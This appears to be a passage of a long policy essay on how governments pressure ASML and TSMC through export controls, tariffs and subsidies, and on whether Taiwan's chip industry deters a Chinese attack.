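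Washington has leverage over ASML, despite the company's monopoly, because it can block American parts for Chinese orders alone. That would do American chipmakers little harm, whereas cutting off all of ASML's American parts would be a poor threat because Intel and TSMC's factory in Arizona need its machines. The Dutch could retaliate by withholding machines from American factories, but that would hurt some of ASML's best customers and risk its supply of light sources from San Diego.

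ASML's main argument against tighter controls is that they will push China to develop its own machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also said that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened service revenue at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, about 3 percent of sales. Dassen's figure therefore probably includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese customers would not buy if ASML could not maintain them.

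Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. That fits ASML's warning, but Beijing was funding domestic equipment long before the controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out anyway. If he is right, continued sales only delay the loss, though they also fund research that helps ASML stay ahead in the meantime.

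Dutch ministers took up the company's case. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied Congress in person in June, a step he called exceptional, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In late November he told the Dutch parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do", according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. He said the government would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the bill if it passed.

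By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports one concession to the toolmakers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban. The concession's value depends on how often officials grant permission. The original Senate bill also had a licence system for servicing, but required officials to refuse applications. ASML and the Dutch government had softened the bill but not stopped it.

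### What China was buying

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | About 40% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| 2026 | 19% in the first quarter, 23% in the third |

China's share rose after Washington and The Hague began to restrict sales, because Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy what they still could. By one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that two memory makers have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would take time to affect Chinese chipmakers, so Washington has more to gain from restricting service. Without it, their output would suffer within 12 to 18 months. Critics reply that Chinese companies could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart to learn from them.

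ASML's sales to China are falling much less than their share of its total sales. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives China's share of total sales, including service, as 29.1 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. That is about €9.5 billion of the €32.7 billion ASML sold in 2025, and about €8.9 billion of the €44 billion to €45 billion it expects to sell in 2026. Sales to China would fall by about 6 percent, while sales to everyone else would rise by more than half as companies build chip factories for AI. Losing China would hurt ASML less than before, which made it easier for American lawmakers to dismiss its complaints.

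### Project Beethoven

In early 2024 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that the company might have to invest abroad if conditions in the Netherlands did not improve. ASML recruits many engineers from other countries, and parliament had just voted to cut a tax break for them. The break let employers pay 30 percent of a foreign recruit's salary tax-free, which saved someone earning €100,000 roughly €14,000 a year. Politicians also wanted fewer foreign students. Housing, road capacity and electricity connections were running short around Eindhoven.

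On 28 March 2024 the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion plan. NL Times' *Over €2.5 billion confirmed for Eindhoven area, technical education* reports that more than €1 billion was for infrastructure and €425 million for housing. Much of the rest was for technical education. According to Techzine's *Can 2.5 billion euros keep ASML in the Netherlands?*, about €800 million of the total came from Eindhoven itself. A later government reversed most of the cut to the tax break.

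ASML welcomed the Beethoven plan but at first said it was still deciding where to grow. In April it signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven for an expansion near the city with room for up to 20,000 jobs. If all those jobs appear and none would have come without the plan, the public will have paid about €125,000 for each. ASML expected the first employees to move in around 2028, so as of late 2026 the expansion was still mostly at the planning stage. The public side is also delayed, and Bits&Chips has reported officials' warnings that Beethoven is stagnating.

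A letter of intent is much weaker than General Electric's promise to France, which carried a penalty for each missing job. But that penalty did not create the jobs, and the Dutch money is less exposed to a broken promise because the homes, roads, power lines and trained engineers it pays for will remain useful to the chip maker NXP and other companies in the region if ASML grows elsewhere.

ASML could not credibly have threatened to leave altogether. It assembles machines from the parts of thousands of suppliers, many of which are around Eindhoven and work closely with its engineers. Zeiss and TRUMPF are in southern Germany, within a day's drive. A move would have disrupted production for years while customers were waiting for machines, and many employees would have stayed behind. ASML would also still have been subject to American export law, which applies because of the parts in the machine,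 wherever it is assembled.

Wennink threatened to put new jobs abroad, which was credible because ASML already had factories in California and Connecticut and could expand there without closing anything in Veldhoven. The government had reason to worry even though ASML's headquarters would have stayed. Each expansion would bring more engineers and suppliers to another country and make the next threat easier to carry out.

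## TSMC between Taipei and Washington

TSMC, the largest buyer of ASML's newest machines, also deals with both its home government and a stronger one in Washington. The Taiwanese state founded the company, but Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, so Taipei has less room than The Hague to refuse an American request. TSMC has pledged to spend $265 billion on factories in Arizona, but only one was in mass production by the end of 2026.

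### A company that the state founded

In 1976 a Taiwanese government laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and began training engineers to use it. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, a former head of Texas Instruments' chip business, to run the institute, and soon asked him to start a company. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. When TSMC began in 1987, the government supplied just under half of the capital. The Dutch electronics group Philips put in a little over a quarter, along with production technology and patent licences. Officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to provide the rest.

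Most chip companies then designed and made their own products. Chang's company would make chips designed by other companies and design none of its own. Suppose a modern factory costs $20 billion and lasts five years, or $4 billion a year. If it processes 480,000 wafers a year, the factory adds about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer. At half that volume, it adds about $16,700. Few designers sell enough chips to fill such a factory, but TSMC can fill it with orders from many of them. Because TSMC sells no chips of its own, Nvidia and Apple can also send it their designs without helping a competitor.

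Philips sold its last TSMC shares in 2008, and the government has sold most of its own. *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that the government's National Development Fund is still the largest shareholder, with 1.65 billion shares. That is about 6.4 percent of the company. The fund's dividend for the second quarter of 2026 was about $360 million. The fund has a seat on the board, but the other shareholders, most of them foreign, can easily outvote it. Beijing has more say over ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary with a 1 percent stake than Taipei has over TSMC, because Beijing's stake carries special rights.

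### What Taipei can forbid

Taiwan's economics ministry reviews large investments abroad. A 2025 revision of the industrial innovation law, aimed mainly at TSMC, lets officials attach conditions to them to protect national security or the economy, according to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*. Between December 2020 and September 2026, the ministry cleared seven transfers totaling $44 billion to TSMC's American subsidiary, according to ANI's *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion* (2026). The largest, $20 billion, came in July 2026.

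The ministry also controls which technology goes abroad. Chipmakers name each generation of technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In June 2024 the ministry approved a second TSMC factory in Japan for chips of 6 to 12 nanometres. When TSMC decided to make 3-nanometre chips there instead, it had to apply again, and the ministry approved the change in March 2026 (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*).

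Officials follow a principle known as "N-1", under which factories abroad must stay at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan, but they have not applied it consistently. In November 2024 the economics minister, J.W. Kuo, told parliament that TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips abroad (Taipei Times, 2024). Soon afterwards he said this was the company's decision, according to The Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S.* In March 2025, days after TSMC had promised another $100 billion for Arizona, a different minister confirmed in parliament that N-1 would apply to the new factories (TVBS News, 2025).

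Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* describes a stricter proposal, N-2, that would keep foreign factories two generations behind. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and expects to start on their main successor, A14, by 2028. N-1 therefore already allows 3-nanometre production abroad, but N-2 would delay it until A14 starts. The second Arizona factory, which is meant to make 3-nanometre chips from 2027, would have to wait. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* (2025) notes that TSMC planned to introduce another process, A16, in late 2026, alongside an improved 2-nanometre version. If officials count A16 as a new generation, both rules would allow more advanced production abroad sooner.

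N-1 also allows TSMC to move most of its business abroad. In the second quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips made up 3 percent of its wafer revenue, while the 3- and 5-nanometre generations made up 63 percent, according to Verdict's *TSMC adds $100bn to US Arizona plan* (2026). The 2-nanometre share is growing quickly, but the rule does not limit how much capacity TSMC may build abroad for older generations.

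The opposition Kuomintang wants such a limit. Its bill would restrict the scale of production abroad and require parliament's approval before companies use advanced Taiwanese chip technology there. Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister since 2025, warns that companies would respond by moving their research abroad, where they could use the results freely. Tseng Hsien-ying, a former TSMC engineer who advises the Kuomintang, replies that the law would stop technology from leaving under foreign pressure or through bad political decisions (Fakti.bg's *Тайван пред дилема* reports both views). The bill would also give Taiwan's negotiators protection they now lack, because a minister who needs a vote in parliament is harder to press than one who can approve a factory alone. But if Washington insisted anyway, the talks could end in the deadlock that such commitments risk.

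Taiwan's penalties are either very small or too large to use. Exporters that break the rules on sensitive technology face fines of up to NT$3 million, or suspension of their trading rights for a month to a year, according to Law.asia's *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*. TSMC takes in NT$3 million in sales about every 19 seconds. A month's suspension would cost it roughly $13 billion in sales and halt much of the world's electronics industry, so no government is likely to impose one. Refusing an investment application is a more credible threat because the factories in Taiwan would keep running. The main drawback would be a dispute with the United States.

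### Electricity, water and land

The state also controls much of what TSMC needs at home. State-owned utilities supply its power and water, and the company leases land for most of its factories in government science parks. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. During the 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for industry.

Officials could hardly cut off a factory to punish the company, because Taiwan would lose the exports. But they can make it easier to expand at home, and a shortage gives TSMC a reason to build elsewhere. In October 2023 it dropped a planned expansion at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents resisted losing their land. It has kept building on other sites, and by September 2026 it had 19 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan and was working on 13 more.

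### How Washington applies pressure

Washington has used export controls, money and tariffs to influence TSMC. An export rule announced in May 2020 forced the company to stop making Huawei's chips that September. Huawei had accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's sales in 2019, but Apple, AMD and others quickly took over the capacity, and TSMC's sales grew in 2020. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory the same day the Commerce Department announced the rule. The timing suggests that TSMC wanted goodwill in Washington, though the factory was already under discussion.

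A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires chipmakers to presume that many processors made at 16 nanometres or below are restricted AI chips unless an approved designer vouches for them, which leaves TSMC to do the checking. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was holding back some shipments while it reviewed them, but the company has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Taipei is also moving its rules closer to Washington's, as the Dutch did. It plans to make unauthorised exports of advanced AI chips and servers to China a crime, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

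In 2024 the Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and offered up to $5 billion in loans for a plan then worth $65 billion. The grants covered about a tenth of the cost, and a tax credit was worth more. Congress amended the credit in 2025, and it now refunds 35 percent of the cost of a chip factory if construction begins by the end of 2026. For a $20 billion factory, that is $7 billion.

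President Trump preferred tariffs. In August 2025 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. It put a 25 percent duty on certain advanced processors but exempted those for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25 percent duty on all of them would have cost American importers about $36 billion. The importers have no other supplier of comparable size, so a duty without the exemption would have hurt the AI boom that Trump was promoting.

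Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to making chips in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). By 26 November 2026 the administration had still not announced it, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. The threat still matters, because a company planning factories that will run for decades has to allow for a tariff that a president could impose within months.

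In September 2025 Lutnick had also proposed a "50-50" split, under which the United States would make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the rest. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied within days that her negotiators had never agreed to this and would not. No American law could have forced TSMC to divide its production that way, so Washington had to seek the split through a trade deal.

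### The memorandum of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 Taipei and Washington signed a memorandum on investment. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

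The two sums total $500 billion, but not all of it is new money. Lutnick said the investment total included the $100 billion that TSMC had promised in 2025, DW reported. If TSMC's further $100 billion of July 2026 also counts, only $50 billion remains for all other Taiwanese companies. The memorandum sets no deadline, and Cheng said the timing was up to the companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026).

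A guarantee costs the government money only if a borrower fails to repay. If banks lent the full $250 billion, borrowers defaulted on 2 percent of it and the banks recovered half of the defaulted amount, Taiwan would pay $2.5 billion. TSMC earned $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and hardly needs the guarantees, so they matter more to its smaller suppliers.

In return, Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and promised special treatment under any future chip tariff. A company building a plant in the United States may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is complete. Taiwan's government says the tariff on imports above the quota will be at most 15 percent (UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*).

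A company that builds an American plant for 100,000 wafers a year can import 250,000 duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. Once the plant is running, its output and the imports together still let the company supply American customers with 250,000 wafers without paying duty, 40 percent of them made in the United States. Lutnick said in January that he wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. The match may be a coincidence, since he was describing the whole supply chain, but the quota clearly rewards a company for moving towards that share. Kung rejected the 40 percent goal and projected that Taiwan would still make about 80 percent of chips of 5 nanometres or below in 2036.

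The lower general tariff soon mattered less. In February the Supreme Court struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and by November Taiwan's ordinary manufactured goods faced a tariff of only 10 percent, under a different law. On 25 November the administration proposed raising it to 15 percent, the rate Taiwan had already accepted, according to UDN's *美232半導體關稅？* (2026). Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that the proposal exempts chips and that a final decision is due by 11 March 2027. The court's ruling does not affect Section 232, so the memorandum mainly gave Taiwan protection against a chip tariff that did not yet exist.

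A wider trade agreement followed in February, and Taiwan's government must submit it to parliament for review. Taiwan also plans to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment by 2029, more than half of it liquefied natural gas and crude oil (USTR, *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*).

### What TSMC has pledged and what it has built

| Announced | Total pledged | Planned in Arizona | What Washington was doing |
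|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One factory | Cutting Huawei off from foreign chipmakers |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two factories | Preparing grants for chip factories |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three factories | Offering TSMC grants and loans |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre | Threatening chip tariffs |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Twelve factories and packaging plants, and a research centre | Considering a broad chip tariff |

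TSMC has built far less in Arizona than it has pledged. Its first factory there has been in mass production since late 2024. The second should follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The $44 billion that Taipei has cleared is 17 percent of the pledge, but actual spending may differ because the American subsidiary can also use grants, loans and its own earnings. TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, and C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, expects 18,000 new jobs there eventually.

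TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. If a third of that went to Arizona every year, investing $265 billion there would take about 13 years. Wei has said that the timing of the four factories he added in July depends on the "market situation", according to RTTNews' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing To Reportedly Invest Additional $100 Bln In Arizona, US* (2026).

TSMC's newest process, most of its capacity and most of its research are still in Taiwan. Taiwan's economy was on course to grow by more than 12 percent in 2026, so the move abroad has not yet hollowed it out. Taiwan's share could fall later. In 2025, when TSMC planned six factories in Arizona, Wei expected the completed site to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Kung made his projection of 80 percent for Taiwan before TSMC announced the four additional factories,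 which will mostly make 2-nanometre or newer chips.

### The announcement of 4 December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Trump and Wei attended a ceremony in Phoenix to begin the fifth phase of construction. Wei recalled raising TSMC's investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, then said, "Today I'm here to announce another 100 billion", according to AFP's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026). That makes $265 billion, the total TSMC had already given in July.

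Trump added the new sum to the July total and announced $365 billion. He repeated the figure several times and corrected Lutnick, who had said $265 billion. AP reported that TSMC then confirmed its plan was still $265 billion, with no timetable for reaching it. A company spokesperson said the $100 billion was the sum announced in July, but a White House official stood by $365 billion (24 Chasa's *Инвестициите на TSMC в Аризона ще са 265 млрд. долара*). Some news reports, including Stimson's (2026) *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, carried the higher figure.

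Wei joked at the ceremony that "every time you meet with POTUS, you need to add $100 billion". Announcing the same money twice gave the president something to celebrate without committing TSMC to anything new. A pledge without a date is also easy to postpone. Even General Electric's promise to France, which had a date and a penalty, produced only 25 of the 1,000 promised jobs.

### Pressure or demand?

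Trump credits his tariffs for the investment. Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* reports that he said in Phoenix that he rewards companies that build in the United States and penalises those that don't. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July pledge to the January deal. The timing in the table supports both accounts, as does the cost of building abroad. TSMC warned in 2025 that its foreign factories would reduce its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, by 2 to 4 percentage points. A three-point reduction would have cost it about $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

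Wei attributed the July pledge to "strong multiyear demand from our leading U.S. customers", according to AP's *Taiwan Chipmaker TSMC Pledges Another $100B to Expand U.S. Chipmaking* (2026). TSMC's profit had risen 77 percent in a year, and it was also expanding in Taiwan and Japan, where Trump's tariffs gave it no reason to build. Leaders of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm spoke at the ceremony in December. The tax credit gave TSMC another reason to start the fifth phase before the end of the year.

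These explanations overlap, because American customers want chips made in the United States partly to avoid tariffs and partly because they worry about a war over Taiwan. Demand better explains how much TSMC is building worldwide, but pressure explains more of the decision to put so much of it in Arizona, where building costs more than in Taiwan. Politics has even more influence on the size of the pledges, since TSMC does not have to say when it will spend the money.

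TSMC has not accepted every American request. It has told Texas officials that whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there depends on a property tax cut. It is also discussing a role in Terafab, a large chip plant that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas. Musk wants his companies to run the plant, but Wei insists that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC".

TSMC's factories in Arizona make the United States less dependent on Taiwan but no less dependent on TSMC. Washington needs a competitor to TSMC to reduce that dependence, and in August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov. That is less than a third of the $29.4 billion in capital spending that TSMC's board approved at a single meeting in August 2026.

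## Whether chip dependence protects Taiwan

Many Taiwanese worry that the Arizona factories will make the island less safe. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, and they believe that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack. This idea is called the silicon shield. The journalist Craig Addison coined the term in 2000 and published a book about it a year later. Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, summarises the book's argument: Taiwan's dominance in computer hardware gave the United States and other rich countries strong reasons to prevent an assault. Today's version relies mostly on advanced chips, and it has four premises:

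1. China needs Taiwan's chips and would lose them if it attacked.
2. The United States needs the chips enough to fight for the island.
3. China's leaders know both of these things.
4. The resulting cost is greater than the value they place on ruling Taiwan.

Suppose that, leaving chips aside, Beijing would lose 40 units from casualties and sanctions if it invaded Taiwan, and another 80 if the United States fought. With a 50 percent chance of American intervention, its expected loss is 40 + 40 = 80. If losing the chips adds 20, and America's need for them raises the chance of intervention to 60 percent, the expected loss rises to 40 + 20 + 48 = 108. In this example, the chips change Beijing's decision only if it values Taiwan at between 80 and 108. At 70 it would stay out even without them, and at 150 it would attack anyway.

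### What Beijing wants

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China values control of Taiwan too highly for the threat of losing TSMC to deter it. China's desire to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian. If Chinese leaders choose force, they will already have accepted the economic consequences.

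The history supports the first half of this argument. Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, some three decades before TSMC existed, so chips did not create China's motive. But a government can want something badly and still wait until acting would do it less harm, and China has waited since 1949. The age of its claim therefore does not show that its leaders would ignore the consequences of acting on it.

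China's dependence on Taiwan's chips has also changed. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Since 2020 Washington has stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and restricted sales of the best AI processors to China. Chinese factories still buy many other Taiwanese chips, but the threat of losing chips that Washington already blocks cannot deter China from invading.

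### Threatening to destroy the factories

In *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States announce in advance that they would destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They doubted that the two governments could count on defeating an invasion, so they wanted to punish China for a successful one. Destroying the factories would deprive China's own electronics industry of its supplier and make Taiwan "positively costly to maintain". Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later supported the idea and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940.

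Beijing might not believe a threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded. Once Taiwan had lost the war, destroying them would gain its defenders little and would impoverish the people they had been trying to protect. McKinney and Harris suggested that an automatic mechanism could carry out the threat once an invasion was confirmed. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy the industry in peacetime.

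A Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the proposal helps Chinese propaganda. In early 2023 Chinese state media began to discuss an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, soon repeated the phrase. Taiwanese who believe the claim may be less willing to resist. The article also argues that destruction is unnecessary because the factories need American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which China could not maintain if Washington barred those companies from helping. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) likewise argues that fears of China seizing the factories and overtaking the United States are overblown.

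The factories might not run even for the first few months after an invasion. According to press reports, ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how such a switch would work. Its main advantage over withdrawing maintenance would be speed, since unserviced machines deteriorate gradually. It would also do far less damage than bombing, which makes its use more plausible. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

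All these measures would deny an invader the factories. They can deter a government that would invade partly to get them, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing would have the factories among its reasons for invading.

### A shield made of many suppliers

Pham and Scholten give the dependence of Taiwan's factories on foreign suppliers a larger role. They think that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, because its army could run the captured factories. An invader can seize oil fields and use the oil, as Japan did in Southeast Asia in the Second World War, but a captured chip factory would still need Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

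The study behind this argument is *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). It examines all international crises and whether they escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by the conditions present and looks for combinations that nearly always came with the same outcome. For example, if the two sides depended on complex supply chains in 20 crises and 18 of these did not escalate, the consistency would be 0.9. A researcher could compare that figure with the one for crises between countries that traded mostly raw materials. A 2023 conference paper of the same title introduced the study's main variable, the internationally sourced inputs in the goods that countries trade.

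The study finds that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm it. But the method does not measure how much safety each additional supplier adds, and a study of crises leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises. Countries that share complex supply chains are also often rich or allied, which may be why they don't fight. Few if any earlier crises involved a product whose manufacture was as concentrated as that of advanced chips, so the case for Taiwan depends more on the study's separate analysis of the chip industry.

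The testudo also requires several governments to act together. Pham and Scholten warn that American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe, and China can put pressure on suppliers too. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese exports of germanium, a metal used in chipmaking, to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

### Would the United States fight for chips?

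The premise that the United States would intervene because it needs Taiwan's chips matters most, since American forces could help defeat an invasion, while a chip shortage could only make China regret it. The United States does need those chips. Liu cites estimates that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by more than 50 percent, and TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter.

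Dependence on Taiwanese chips gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker one to join a war that has already begun. Damage or interrupted supplies would probably stop the factories soon after fighting began, and sending the navy would not restart them quickly. Defense Priorities, which is sceptical of American military commitments, argues that a war between the United States and China would do far more harm than any chip shortage.

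The available estimates support the view that chip dependence protects Taiwan. The Lowy Institute quotes a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost $10 trillion, about 10 percent of world GDP in 2024. The estimate assumes that the United States is drawn into a local conflict, and it includes trade barriers and a financial shock as well as the loss of chips. China's GDP would fall by about 17 percent in the first year and America's by about 7 percent. In a second scenario, a year-long blockade without a war between the two countries, GDP would fall by about 9 percent in China, about 3 percent in the United States and 5 percent worldwide.

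Chips account for only part of these sums. Elliott and Jackson value the goods that contain chips at about $5 trillion a year, so losing all of them for a year would cause a direct loss equal to half of Bloomberg's $10 trillion estimate for a war. A war with the United States would therefore be ruinous for China even if Taiwan made no chips, which suggests that dependence on Taiwan's chips adds less to deterrence than the $10 trillion implies.

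The United States also had reasons to support Taiwan before it needed the island's chips. It sent aircraft carriers near Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was still a modest company. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons but leaves open whether the United States would fight, so Beijing cannot know. The two countries' shared need for chips does not settle the question. A Hoover Institution study treats China's dependence on foreign chip technology as a possible economic deterrent, but calls military strength and the will to use it a core component of deterrence.

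### Pressure without an invasion

China could also use its coast guard to impose a quarantine. It could announce that ships bound for Taiwan must submit to Chinese customs inspection, then stop a few of them. A blockade is an act of war, but Beijing could describe these inspections as ordinary law enforcement. Shipping companies might comply or stay away, and insurers would raise their premiums.

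Taiwan imports almost all of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and its gas stocks last about eleven days. TSMC uses close to a tenth of the island's power, so if China cut off gas shipments without firing a shot, the government might have to choose between the factories and households within weeks. Any American escort ship that used force would then seem to have started the fighting. In *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it*, Chandran (2026) interviews Eyck Freymann, a Hoover fellow who considers Taiwan's chip shield real but overrated and makes a similar point about a crisis without shooting.

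A quarantine would let Beijing decide how much damage to do. It could let fuel tankers through but delay other cargo, or leave the chip trade alone while it demanded political concessions. Most finished chips leave the island by air, so foreign buyers might notice little at first. Chip dependence protects Taiwan best against an attack that would stop all production, which a quarantine need not do.

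Pham and Scholten reply that foreign suppliers could deter such measures as well, if governments made clear in advance what would trigger retaliation. But cutting China off from chip tools and software is a severe penalty that would also cost the suppliers their Chinese sales. Beijing may doubt that the Netherlands or Germany would impose it in response to coast guard inspections of three ships. A penalty that starts small, such as delaying licences for as long as inspections continue, would be easier to believe.

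### Do factories abroad weaken the shield?

Pham and Scholten argue that if American factories could supply enough chips, the United States would lose less in a war over Taiwan and might be less willing to defend it. Taiwanese critics of the Arizona expansion make the same argument. Senior Taiwanese science officials want research on the newest processes to stay on the island. Taiwan called Washington's 40 percent goal "impossible" in February 2026, according to a Reuters report that the Stimson Center cites. The Stimson Center interprets the goal as meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips, which would require moving much less production than 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity. It also finds that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

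Defending his "50-50" proposal in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan while depending on the island for almost all of its chips, because a war would cut off the supply just when American forces needed it. Taiwanese officials present the factories as a way to bind the two countries together, and describe Taiwan as a "battery" for American industry. The Stimson Center thinks that joint investment in AI could strengthen the "silicon shield", partly because the American AI industry will rely on factories in Taiwan for years, however TSMC's plants in Arizona turn out.

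Pham and Scholten consider TSMC's Arizona factories a useful hedge as long as the rest of the supply chain remains spread among allies. They oppose rebuilding the whole chain in the United States.

How much TSMC's Arizona site weakens Taiwan's protection depends on which American needs it can cover. Even the 30 percent of TSMC's newest capacity that Wei expected there would leave American companies far short, but in an emergency the government could reserve the output for weapons, hospitals and power grids. The United States could then get through a war without Taiwan's chips, though at great expense. It cannot yet do so because so little of the site has been built.

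Factories in Arizona may still make Taiwan safer. Lutnick's point is strongest if the United States would defend Taiwan for reasons other than chips, because a domestic chip supply would then help American forces keep fighting. If chips are the main reason, the same supply gives the United States a way to stay out. American conduct before TSMC mattered suggests there are other reasons, though a president who bargains over tariffs with allies may weigh them differently.

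### Why being indispensable does not last

In Ketagalan Media, the aerospace engineer Tang Meng Kit compares the shield with the Confederacy's cotton strategy in the American Civil War. In 1861 the South grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton, and its leaders expected Britain and France to intervene rather than go without. British mills had stockpiled cotton, and when it ran short, Lancashire suffered severe unemployment. But buyers turned to Egypt and India, and neither Britain nor France entered the war. Russia's gas exports to Europe gave it similar power in 2022, until European governments found other suppliers at great expense.

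In both cases the seller tried to use the dependence as a weapon, which Taiwan has not done with its chips. Chips are also much harder to replace than cotton, as Tang acknowledges. But customers can try to reduce their dependence before the seller threatens them. The United States is paying for chip factories at home because it fears losing Taiwan, and China is building its own chip industry because Washington has already cut off part of its supply.

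China's progress in chipmaking could weaken the shield even if TSMC never finished another factory in Arizona. In the earlier example, if China learned to make half the chips it would lose by attacking, the cost of attacking would fall by 10. Pham and Scholten therefore want export controls to be narrow, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them, so that China has less reason to replace foreign suppliers. They concede that someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer to keep China's technology behind.

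*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) uses a model in which trade determines how much rival countries would lose in a war. That loss affects both the concessions needed to avoid war and the chance that a dispute ends peacefully. A country that reduces its own dependence can concede less in negotiations, but it also has less to lose if they fail.

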